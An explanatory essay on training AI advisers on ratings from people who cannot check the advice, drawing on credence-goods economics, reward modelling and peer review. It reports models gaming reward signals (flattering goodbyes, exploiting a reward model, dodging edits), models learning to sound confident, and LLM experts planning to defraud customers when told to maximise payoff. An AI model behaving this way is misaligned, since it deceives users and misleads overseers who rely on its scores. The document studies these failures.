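# Training AI advisers on ratings from people who cannot check the advice

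## Why good advice can be hard to tell from bad, and why that matters in training

Companies that build AI chatbots train them in part on people's opinions of their answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The company uses many such choices to fit an automatic score, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This method suits questions where a reader can see which answer is better, such as which of two summaries is clearer. But people also ask chatbots about their medical, financial, legal and personal problems. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites industry reports that 62% to 74% of younger American adults use generative AI to manage their finances. On such questions, the rater often cannot tell whether the advice is correct, and its consequences may take weeks or years to appear.

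In an invented example, a 52-year-old office worker has a pension with a former employer that will pay her a fixed income from age 65 until she dies. She can leave it there or exchange it for a lump sum in her own investment account. She asks a chatbot whether to move it, and the chatbot produces two answers. In the first, it recommends staying, lists what she would give up by moving, and adds that poor health or a badly funded scheme could change the conclusion. In the second, it recommends moving, without reservations, and gives a projected balance at 65 and steps for making the transfer. Both answers are polite and readable, and neither contains a mistake that a lay reader would notice. Staying is the better advice for her, given everything anyone could know today, but she may not find that out until she is 75, if she ever does.

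A rater is anyone whose judgement becomes training data. Here the rater could be the worker herself, a paid annotator who has never met her, or a pensions professional.

### Five obstacles

Five things can stop a rater from telling which answer is better. They often occur together, but fixing one may not help with another.

The simplest reason is that the rater lacks the knowledge. Comparing the two pension answers requires some idea of what a guaranteed income is worth, how yearly charges reduce an investment, and how long people of 52 can expect to live. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the economics of expert services, cites Swiss figures that suggest how much such knowledge matters. The average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families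 may differ from other people in other ways too, but the gap is what one would expect if informed patients turn down operations they do not need.

To judge advice, an annotator needs both to see the evidence the adviser saw and to be able to interpret it. Suppose the worker uploaded the old scheme's accounts and a letter from her doctor, but the annotator sees only her question and the two answers. Even a pensions specialist would then be guessing whether the scheme is sound. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the folk wisdom that you should ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. As they later point out, this works only if the customer can tell that the part came from her own car and knows an oil filter from an air filter.

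The rater also has to choose before the results of the advice are known. A badly repaired machine may run for a while before it fails, and a pension that someone should have left alone may look healthy for twenty years.

Waiting does not settle the matter either, because nobody sees what the other advice would have led to. If the worker moves her pension and lives comfortably at 75, she knows that moving did not ruin her, but not whether it was the better choice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe the same problem in car repair. A customer whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new engine he paid for or only an adjustment to the old one. An actuary could at least work out what the old pension scheme would have paid, but no one can do a similar calculation for advice on whether to leave a marriage.

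Finally, good advice can end badly by chance. Even if staying was good advice, the worker might draw her fixed income for two years and die at 67, whereas the lump sum would have gone to her children. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that many medical treatments succeed only some of the time, so a failed treatment is weak evidence of a careless doctor. One bad outcome is likewise weak evidence of bad advice, and this kind of noise shrinks only over many cases.

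### Credence goods

Economists have studied services of this sort since the 1970s. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality the buyer learns by using them. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The operation was worth having only if the appendix was diseased, and the patient has to take the surgeon's word for that.

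*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that later writers have used the term in two senses. In the first, the buyer does not know what she needs but does notice how well off she ends up. In the second, she knows what she wants but cannot check whether she got it, as with organic food. Pension advice has elements of both, because the worker does not know which arrangement suits her and will not know for decades how well it has served her.

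Sellers can exploit this ignorance by doing too little (undertreatment), doing too much (overtreatment), or billing for work they never did (overcharging). For financial advice, where products differ in kind more than in amount, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, prefer the word mistreatment for a service that does not fit the client. Their review collects field studies in which researchers sent out undercover customers. When one patient who needed no dental work visited 180 Swiss dentists, 50 of them recommended treatment. Insurance agents in India recommended a suitable life insurance product as rarely as 5% of the time, and commonly steered customers towards products with better commissions. Another undercover study found that financial advisers also tended to favour products that paid them well.

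Four remedies recur in this literature. Liability makes the adviser responsible for inadequate service, so the pension adviser pays compensation if the transfer was unsuitable. Verifiability lets the client confirm which service she received, so the adviser cannot bill her for a different one. Reputation lets clients avoid advisers who served them badly before. Separating diagnosis from sale, an idea that goes back to Darby and Karni, means whoever recommends the transfer earns nothing from it.

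In theory, liability or verifiability alone is enough. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove this for a market in which customers are similar and go through with the treatment once an expert has made the diagnosis. If experts must solve the problem but customers cannot see how, competition leads experts to charge the same price for every service, so they gain nothing by exaggerating the problem. If customers can see which service they get, experts do best by setting prices that give the same profit margin on every service, so they have no reason to recommend the wrong one.

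People in laboratories behave differently. Dulleck and colleagues ran markets with 936 participants, switching liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on and off in all sixteen combinations. Liability had a large effect on efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved. Verifiability had at best a minor effect, and reputation had little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers still provided too little. Separating diagnosis from treatment has also had mixed results. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which one participant made the diagnosis and another provided the treatment. Overtreatment fell by 26% and undertreatment rose by 19%. Efficiency rose by 5%, which was not statistically significant.

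Liability did best of the remedies in the laboratory, but it is also hard to apply to advice with distant consequences. It has to last for years to cover slow failures, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that over those years things go wrong for reasons unrelated to the expert. A court deciding in 2050 whether a chatbot's pension advice was negligent would face most of the same obstacles as a rater today.

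### An adviser that need not be cheating

This theory assumes that the expert knows the truth and may hide it. The mechanic sees that a new gasket would be enough but sells the whole cooler. Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave out experts who lack skill or skimp on the diagnosis, because they consider those problems less specific to credence goods.

An AI adviser can go wrong by another route. The ratings themselves shape what it recommends and how it phrases the recommendation. If raters like a crisp case for moving a pension, training makes crisp cases for moving pensions more common, and nobody at the company need have meant to deceive anyone. The usual remedies then lose much of their grip. Separating diagnosis from sale removes a commission, but the chatbot may never have had one. Reputation depends on customers who notice bad service, and here the customers who cannot notice it may be the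 very people supplying the ratings. (A company may also have products to push through its chatbot, in which case the old problem comes back on top of the new one.)

Economists have begun to put language models into these markets, so far mostly in the role of the traditional expert. Erlei used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. In each market, four experts competed for four customers, whose problems were equally likely to be small or large. The experts could diagnose every problem perfectly, then choose between a cheap treatment that cures only small problems and an expensive one that cures both. When the model played both sides, every customer entered the market under liability, but none did in any simulation where no rules restrained the experts. Without a stated goal, the model showed a strong tendency to defraud. When told to maximise its own payoff, it planned to give the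 cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, but when told to care about fairness or the total payoff, it planned mostly honest treatment.

Erlei also had human customers deal with the model, which played for a human's profit. Without rules, 44% to 50% of customers approached the model, while 66% approached human experts. Under liability, the shares were nearly equal, at 77% or 78%. When human experts could delegate to the model and choose its goal, the market without rules reached 74% of its potential income if customers could see that choice, and just over half if they could not.

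Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, and let some markets run for sixteen rounds. Customers, also played by the model, entered the market once prices had dropped. Experts that were not told to consider the customer kept planning to undertreat in most cases and often in nearly all. Letting customers recognise individual experts raised total income over the sixteen rounds from $234 to $322 when the experts had no stated goal, but lowered it when they were told to maximise their own payoff. Verifiability, which had clearly helped human participants in comparable markets, gave no consistent benefit.

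These results are a reason to ask who writes an AI adviser's instructions. They apply less directly to the pension case, because the experimenters gave the model a perfect diagnosis and, in many conditions, a motive to misuse it. A chatbot trained on ratings from people who cannot judge pension advice may have neither.

### From a choice to a trained adviser

The path from a rater's choice to the chatbot's later behaviour has four steps. Call the two pension answers Stay and Move.

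The chatbot generates both answers to the worker's question, a rater picks one, and the company stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Collections of these records are called preference data. In this basic form, a record doesn't include the rater's reason for the choice or indicate whether the rater knew anything about pensions.

In the third step the company fits a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction: engineers take a language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal state into one number. They link scores to choices with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(Stay) and r(Move) are the two scores, then the probability that a rater prefers Stay is

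$$P(\text{Stay preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{Stay}) - r(\text{Move}))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Inverting the formula gives the lead from the share of votes. If a fraction p of raters prefer Stay, its lead is ln(p/(1 − p)), known as the log-odds. Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, applied to differences between scores.

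Only the difference between two answers' scores affects the predicted probability that raters will prefer one to the other. Adding ten points to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, so a high score does not show that an answer is good in absolute terms. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy. The score reflects whatever aspects of an answer the raters were responding to, and the data determine it poorly on questions unlike those the raters saw. A single score also assumes that preferences are consistent. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the method cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

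In the fourth step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards the kind that score well. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly, but the best-known way to do this, direct preference optimisation, builds on the same formula.

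At no point in these four steps does anyone have to check the advice.

### Random error and systematic error

Raters make mistakes, and for some mistakes the remedy is simply more raters. Suppose informed raters prefer Stay, the better answer, 80% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, so the reward model should put Stay 1.39 points ahead. Now suppose that tiredness or misplaced clicks flip 30% of the labels at random. Stay keeps 70% of its own votes and picks up 30% of Move's:

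0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.62

The log-odds fall to 0.49, so the signal is about a third as strong. It still has the correct sign, and would keep it until half of all labels were flipped.

Suppose instead that the raters cannot check the advice and go by how sure it sounds. They choose the more confident answer 70% of the time. Here the confident answer is Move, which is wrong, so Stay gets 30% of the votes and log-odds of −0.85. The reward model now scores the worse advice higher. Extra votes make matters worse in a particular way, as the chance that a majority picks the wrong answer shows:

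| How the raters choose | Votes for the better answer | Log-odds | Wrong majority among 25 raters | Wrong majority among 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 80% | 1.39 | under 0.1% | practically nil |
| Informed, with 30% of labels flipped at random | 62% | 0.49 | about 11% | under 1% |
| By confidence, where the confident answer is wrong | 30% | −0.85 | about 98% | over 99.9% |

Collecting more votes reduces random error but not systematic error, so the company grows more certain of a biased estimate. With 100 comparisons, the 95% margin around the estimate of −0.85 is roughly ±0.43, and with 10,000 it is ±0.04.

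Adding informed raters helps only if there are enough of them. With these figures, four in ten raters would have to be informed for Stay to tie.

This kind of error is hard to spot because confidence is sometimes a good guide. Suppose that, across all the questions people ask, the more confident answer is right 80% of the time. Raters who follow confidence 70% of the time will then choose the better answer in 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 62% of comparisons, the same as the informed raters with noisy labels. A company that looked only at overall accuracy could not tell the two groups apart. Yet the informed raters are right 62% of the time on every kind of question, while those who follow confidence are right 70% of the time when the more confident answer is correct and 30% when it is wrong. A reward model fitted to the confidence-followers' choices gives an answer 0.85 points for sounding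 surer than its rival. Further training would then push the chatbot towards sounding sure in general, making confidence a poorer guide than it was when the raters relied on it. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) include the possibility that systems may learn to exploit errors in human judgement among the points in researchers' dispute over the method's value.

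The 70% is made up, but the habit behind it is plausible. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who had asked AI systems for legal advice, reports that most described no check before acting on it. A minority compared answers from several models or asked other Reddit users about the advice. The rest found the advice credible because of its form. Some of them may have checked without mentioning it, and people with a legal problem may not behave like paid annotators. Still, a user who acts on an answer because it reads like a lawyer's letter would probably also rate it highly.

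People disagree about what a company should trust when its raters cannot check the advice. Some would keep asking users and lay raters for immediate ratings, because they know their own circumstances and their ratings are cheap and plentiful. Others would ask professionals, which in the pension case means people who advise on pensions for a living. A third group would have a second adviser judge the same case without knowing what the first concluded, and look at where the two disagree. A fourth group thinks no opinion formed at the time is good enough, and would train on what happened after people took the advice or, where that would take decades, on a simulation of it. A fifth group would keep the cheap ratings but audit them, by having someone with better information recheck a sample and by mixing in test cases with known answers.

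## The case for asking users and lay raters straight away

An immediate rating is one given during or right after a conversation, before anyone has acted on the advice. Defenders of these ratings can admit that the office worker doesn't know what a guaranteed income for life is worth. But she knows things that nobody else does, such as that she wants to stop work at 60, or that she would lose sleep over a bad year in the markets. If the chatbot ignores one of these, she notices at once, while a pensions specialist who sees only the transcript may miss it.

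Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), who work at Meta, make this argument in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so training on their choices produces answers that suit the guidelines. Real users, whom the product exists to serve, have goals and values that the guidelines can miss. The user is also the best judge of some qualities of advice, because only she can tell whether she understood the answer or whether it dealt with the question she meant to ask.

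Asking users straight away also lets a company improve its model quickly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. For its code-completion feature, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. A company that waited to see how its pension advice turned out would either leave a faulty model in use for decades or, more likely, replace it long before learning what was wrong with it.

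Ratings also go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Meta's apps. A reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 correctly predicted 57.5% of the choices in a batch from that December, compared with 50% for guessing. A model whose training data included December's choices reached 74.2%.

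Another argument is that individual raters are careless, but their random mistakes cancel out over many ratings. Nie and colleagues tested this by having three annotators judge each pair of answers. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one annotator's label picked at random. On test pairs with unanimous labels, the two models scored 70.9% and 71.0%, compared with 66.8% without the training. Single labels, which are cheaper to collect, therefore worked as well as unanimous ones. But these annotators were judging how engaging a reply was, and Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that raters share.

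### How companies collect immediate ratings

Paid annotators usually compare answers in pairs. At Meta, some annotators read finished conversations and others chat with a character. They pick the more engaging reply, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and sometimes rewrite a poor reply. The team filters the pairs by how much the two replies differ in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model does not learn to prefer replies just because they are longer.

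Users can press a button, typically a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a heart, but few do. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's AI assistant received a heart, and that people often gave one to end a conversation warmly.

Many more users leave implicit feedback, which is evidence they give without meaning to when they copy an answer, carry on talking or ask again in different words. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which a language model sorted the users' messages by type. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, but 26.5% repeated a request with a correction or clarification added. After the fifth turn, that share rose to 83%. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to learn from such messages without any ratings or reward model. Engineers show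 the model the user's follow-up, see how this changes its answer to the original request, and train it towards the changed answer.

### What to make of silence

A copied answer suggests a satisfied user, but an uncopied answer is harder to interpret because plenty of satisfied users never copy anything. Counting every uncopied answer as a failure would penalize good advice, and some kinds more than others. People often paste facts into a document, but they rarely copy a consoling message about a divorce.

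Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a statistical correction. They assume that users copy an answer only if they liked it and were disposed to act. These two conditions give four groups, only one of which can be identified from the log. In the invented figures below, users like 60% of both factual answers and personal conversations, but are disposed to act on 50% of the factual answers and only 5% of the personal conversations.

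| Group | In the log | Factual answers | Personal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked it, disposed to act | Copied | 30% | 3% |
| Liked it, not disposed to act | Not copied | 30% | 57% |
| Disliked it, disposed to act | Not copied | 20% | 2% |
| Disliked it, not disposed to act | Not copied | 20% | 38% |

If y is the chance that the user liked the answer and t the chance that she was disposed to act, then

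$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

For factual answers, the chance that an uncopied answer was liked is 43%, so the missing copy is real evidence against the answer. For personal conversations it is 59%, barely below the 60% chance before anyone looked at the log. Training then counts each uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked, in those proportions. Since nobody knows y or t in advance, the method estimates both, uses them to calculate the proportions, and repeats.

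Wang and colleagues prove that the result is unbiased if the estimated proportions are right. Those proportions are hard to estimate, because the copy rate gives only the product of the two chances. A rate of 3% could come from users who like 60% of answers and act on 5% of those, or from users who like 6% and act on 50% of those. To test the method, the researchers took three collections of explicit ratings, simulated users who often failed to act, and checked how well a reward model could recover the original ratings. On one collection, a model that treated silence as dislike explained 15% of the variation in those ratings, and a model trained with the corrected method explained 52%. On the other two, the figures rose from 12% to 31% and from 55% to 79%.

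The method also assumes that a copy always means approval, but the office worker might copy the pension answer to ask her brother what is wrong with it. The method recovers users' preferences, so if most users like the bad advice to move the pension, even a perfect correction will only measure accurately how much they like it.

### What developers found in production

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written feedback. Two of these, continuing and the thumbs up, were consistent enough to keep, but the team chose not to train the chatbot to maximise them directly.

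One reason was that users seldom reward a clarifying question. They give the thumbs up to the concrete answer that follows, so the model trained on thumbs favoured long answers over questions. This would be harmful in the pension case, where a good adviser asks about the worker's health and the state of the scheme before recommending anything. Users also tend to press the button as they leave, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night, so flattering endings scored well. Other biases had little to do with the reply. The balance of positive and negative reactions varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could score well by recognising the activity.

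Meta therefore uses the two signals only to help rank candidates. A model writes several replies to the same message, the scores help pick the best one, and the chatbot trains on the chosen replies. A flawed signal can still affect which reply is chosen, but the chatbot is not trained to raise the signal as far as possible.

A bad release had also made the team cautious. The reward model for user traffic scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high figure, while the one for internal traffic did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign that the chatbot is exploiting errors in the reward model. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement, which is what Meta wanted from a social product. These results don't show how such signals would perform for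 an adviser.

Han and colleagues had earlier trained directly on a user signal, the heart. Across ten versions of the assistant, their reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. They then trained an assistant partly on that score and tested it on live users. When hearts had a small weight in training, users gave 9.7% more of them and the assistant's helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a larger weight, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, sometimes in conversations that the user had not finished, and the assistant asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The helpfulness score came from annotators' pairwise choices, so training for one kind of immediate rating lowered a score based on another.

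Cursor had the opposite problem. Composer began asking too many clarifying questions because it lost points for bad code but not for code it didn't write. The company noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the scoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that tricks like this are easier to catch with live users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get work done don't put up with them. That is plausible for software, where Cursor hears from users within an hour of a suggested edit. It is less plausible for pension advice, because someone who has just read a fluent but wrong answer would not yet know to complain.

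### What lay people go by in financial advice

Two 2026 papers on financial advice report the same experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence. For *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) recruited 285 American adults online. Each participant read four of eight invented money problems, such as whether to buy travel insurance or pay off a debt, with one piece of advice on each.

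The researchers wrote every piece of advice in three styles, keeping the facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation the same. The AI style was impersonal and full of if-then conditions. The expert style was measured, like a financial planner's, and set out trade-offs and a principle to act on. The forum style was chatty and drew on personal experience. Some participants saw a source label that matched the style, some saw a false label and some saw no label. They rated the advice on ten seven-point scales.

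The table compares the expert style with the AI style, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. A negative number on the two risk questions favours the expert style.

| Rating | All participants | No source label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Fits the person's situation | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Clear reasoning | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| High quality overall | 0.27 | 0.35 |
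| Would trust it | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Would follow it | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Source seems knowledgeable | 0.20 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Could put the person at financial risk | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| A novice could misunderstand it | −0.30 | −0.32 |
| Acknowledges risks | −0.10 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |

Without labels, the expert style still scored higher on eight of the ten ratings, so participants were responding to the writing itself. Correct labels added little to the ratings, though false ones sometimes raised them. The same AI-style advice scored 0.42 higher on both fit and overall quality when it was presented as coming from a planner or a forum than when it had no label.

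Each style combined several features, so the experiment cannot show which features mattered, but *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) offers some clues. Ratings of overall quality were most strongly associated with how knowledgeable the source seemed (a standardised coefficient of 0.49), followed by readability, clarity and fit combined (0.33). The associations were much weaker for whether the advice seemed risky or misleading (−0.09) and whether it acknowledged risks (0.08). Participants gave all these ratings together, so a good general impression may have raised several of them. In a separate task, participants compared all three styles, and 47% ranked the expert style first, 29% the forum style and 24% the AI style. When asked what had guided their ranking, 66% mentioned clear reasoning, 60% ease of reading and only 7% the source.

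Neither paper measured whether the advice was correct. The three versions of each answer recommended the same thing, so if one was wrong, they all were. Among participants who put either the expert or the AI style first, two-thirds chose the expert style. If a company used such rankings as preference data and treated this result as a straight vote between the two styles, its reward model would score the expert style about 0.7 points higher, whatever the advice was.

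### Rating only what the rater can judge

When two answers make the same recommendation, the one people find clearer is probably better, and lay raters are good at identifying it. But a company makes a mistake if it treats the same ratings as evidence that the recommendation is right.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, shows that the usefulness of users' reactions for training depends heavily on what users can see. In his simulations, small AI assistants retrained every night on the day's attempts that users seemed to have approved of. A separate model read the users' reactions and decided which attempts qualified. On a shopping task, the simulated users knew whether they had got the right product. The most careful version of the model ignored any reaction without a clear verdict, and for two weeks it kept four of five assistants close to the level they would have reached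 by learning from true outcomes. By day 60 their performance had declined, apparently because clear verdicts were scarce. On a customer-service task, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database that the assistant was supposed to change. The model interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

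The best-defended version of the view therefore uses immediate ratings for what the rater can judge and something else for the rest. Han and colleagues suggest one way to do this. A company could count hearts only among answers that are already helpful enough, instead of adding the score for hearts to the score for helpfulness. For pensions, the company would first use some other check to establish that staying is the better advice, then use the worker's ratings to choose among answers that recommend staying.

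The two kinds of judgement may be difficult to separate. In the experiment by Kapadia and colleagues, a source label, true or false, raised the same AI-style text's score for how well it fit a person's situation by about 0.4 standard deviations, even though fit sounds like something a user can judge. But those participants were judging for an invented person, and the worker would be judging for herself.

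## The case for having professionals judge the advice

A pensions specialist can judge the two answers without waiting until the office worker is 75. She can check whether the chatbot valued the guaranteed income sensibly, whether it allowed for the worker's health and the state of the scheme, and whether its recommendation follows from the facts. These checks depend only on what anyone could have known when the chatbot gave the advice. If the worker keeps her pension and dies at 67, the advice to keep it was still sound, and a professional could have said so at the time.

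In England and Wales, the government pays for lawyers for some people who cannot afford them, and other lawyers already check the quality of that work. The government revised the marking sheets in 2026 but kept the old ones for older files, so reviewers can judge advice by the standard in force when the client received it (Legal Aid Agency, *Updated Peer Review Quality Guides and Criteria Sheets*, 2026).

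Professional review deals directly with missing knowledge, delay and bad luck. But the specialist still needs to see the worker's documents, and she can only estimate what would have happened with the other choice.

### Judging with and without a list

Doctors can review each other's records in an implicit review, where an expert gives an overall judgement without stated criteria, or an explicit review, where the expert checks the case against criteria written in advance. An implicit reviewer can respond to anything in the case, including things nobody expected, but other people may not be able to tell why she failed it. An explicit review is easier to explain and repeat, but it covers only what someone thought to include in the criteria.

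Many schemes combine the two. In Germany, people who are too ill to work can claim a disability pension, and a physician writes a report on what work they can still do. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* (Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues, 2019) describes how other physicians review these reports. The reviewer first grades 22 items, such as whether the report explains its technical terms and whether the physician did enough tests. A manual describes each grade; for technical terms, the grade depends on whether explanations are missing once, several times or most of the time.

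The reviewer then gives the report one overall rating for whether its argument holds together from the patient's history to the conclusion about work. The rating is green if the argument has no gaps, yellow if a qualified reader could fill the gaps from the report itself, and red if she could not. A report with poor marks on the 22 items can still be usable.

Reviewers need training to apply such a list consistently. *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* (Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues, 2018) tested a three-day course in which physicians marked the same reports, compared their marks and worked towards a consensus. Afterwards, new reviewers' agreement on the overall judgement had a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.12 among physicians who had taken an earlier, less structured course, though the difference could be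 due to chance.

### One review of a law firm, from files to verdict

Legal aid in England and Wales has one of the longest-running schemes for reviewing advice. Sherr and Paterson, in *Professional Competence, Peer Review and Quality Assurance*, explain why its designers chose to have reviewers read case files. Courts often postpone hearings, so a reviewer who came to watch a lawyer might see nothing. Filming needs everyone's consent. Judges showed little enthusiasm for assessing lawyers who appear before them. Actors posing as clients can assess only part of the service. Closed files are cheap to obtain, and they turned out to contain enough information, despite an early worry that they would not. Trial and error suggested a list of about twenty criteria. Reviewers need to read a fair number of files to reach a valid judgement, and they get through fewer with a longer list.

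The Legal Aid Agency's *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026) sets out the current procedure, which reviewers have used more than 6,600 times since 2005. Suppose the agency decides to review a firm that gives housing advice.

A spreadsheet tool picks 15 of the firm's closed files at random, including three spares. The firm can't choose or swap files, and it must hand over each case file in full. It receives a list of the reviewers and names any with a conflict of interest, such as a former employee or someone who recently acted against it. Reviewers don't normally assess firms in their own region. The Legal Aid Agency assigns one of the remaining reviewers at random and does not reveal why it ordered the review. According to the agency, every reviewer's own work has earned at least the second-highest of five ratings.

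The reviewer spends up to 14 hours on 12 files and the report. For each file she fills in the Legal Aid Agency's *Peer Review Housing Criteria* (2026). The questions include how legally correct the advice was, how well it fitted the client's instructions, whether the client got it in time, and whether the adviser harmed the client's position. She scores most answers from 1 (excellent) to 5 (failure in performance) and also gives each file an overall mark.

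She then rates the firm as a whole on the same scale. The agency gives her no formula and tells her not to simply average the files' ratings, because every client deserves competent help and good work for one doesn't make up for bad work for another. A rating of 1, 2 or 3 is a pass.

If the reviewer gives a 4 or 5, the firm has 28 days to object. She then reconsiders the case with a senior reviewer, and a third person checks that they followed the procedure. Sherr and Paterson counted 86 objections by the end of 2006. Of these, 15 led to a better rating and none to a worse one. A firm that fails has broken its contract and must pay for the review. It normally faces a second review about six months later, with a different reviewer and newer files. If it fails again, it can lose its contract.

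Of 1,016 providers of civil legal aid reviewed by November 2006, about 20% failed, though fewer than 2% received the lowest rating. The agency cites research by government statisticians to argue that 12 files are enough for at least 97.5% confidence that a rating reflects the firm's work overall. That figure concerns the sample size and does not show whether the reviewers' standard is the right one. Because the files are closed, reviewers can also often see how the case ended, which may influence how they judge the advice.

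A chatbot transcript resembles a legal file only if it includes whatever the user uploaded. Scottish reviewers can mark a criterion "can't assess" when the file contains too little information. A company could give its raters the same option, so that a pensions specialist who hasn't seen the scheme's accounts doesn't have to guess.

### HealthBench

Few companies could afford such a review for more than a small share of a chatbot's answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. Physicians working with the company have reviewed over 700,000 sample answers in total, less than a thousandth of the number of health messages in a single week. One solution is for professionals to write the criteria and an AI model to apply them.

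OpenAI did this in HealthBench, a test it released in May 2025. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, describes its design. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to produce 5,000 realistic conversations about health. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, with about 48,000 criteria in all. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the model under test replies to the user's last message, and a second model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

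If criterion i carries p<sub>i</sub> points, and m<sub>i</sub> is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it does not, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

A reply's score is the total points for every criterion it meets, including penalties, divided by the most points it could earn.

Inspect Evals illustrates this with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar. She asks what she should know. Reply A below comes from that illustration. Reply B is an invented alternative that doesn't address her fear of needles and includes a made-up test result.

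| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor safety | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommends consulting a professional about doses | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 22 | 8 |
| Score | | 22/22 = 1.00 | 8/22 = 0.36 |

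A single reply can score below zero if its penalties outweigh its points. The score for the whole test is the average over all conversations, with a minimum of zero.

OpenAI also had physicians decide whether sample replies met certain criteria, then compared their verdicts with those of the grader, GPT-4.1. The grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This supports using GPT-4.1 to check whether a reply contains what the physicians asked for, but the comparison doesn't test whether they asked for the right things.

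The choice of grader can still affect the scores. Inspect Evals compared three small models with the physicians' verdicts and found no significant difference between them. Yet when it used one of them, GPT-4o mini, to grade replies, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.51, compared with 0.60 in OpenAI's own test. On especially hard conversations, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.21 instead of 0.02. Inspect Evals used only 250 conversations for each of these runs, which may explain part of the gap, but scores from different graders cannot safely be compared.

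### Newer tests and current scores

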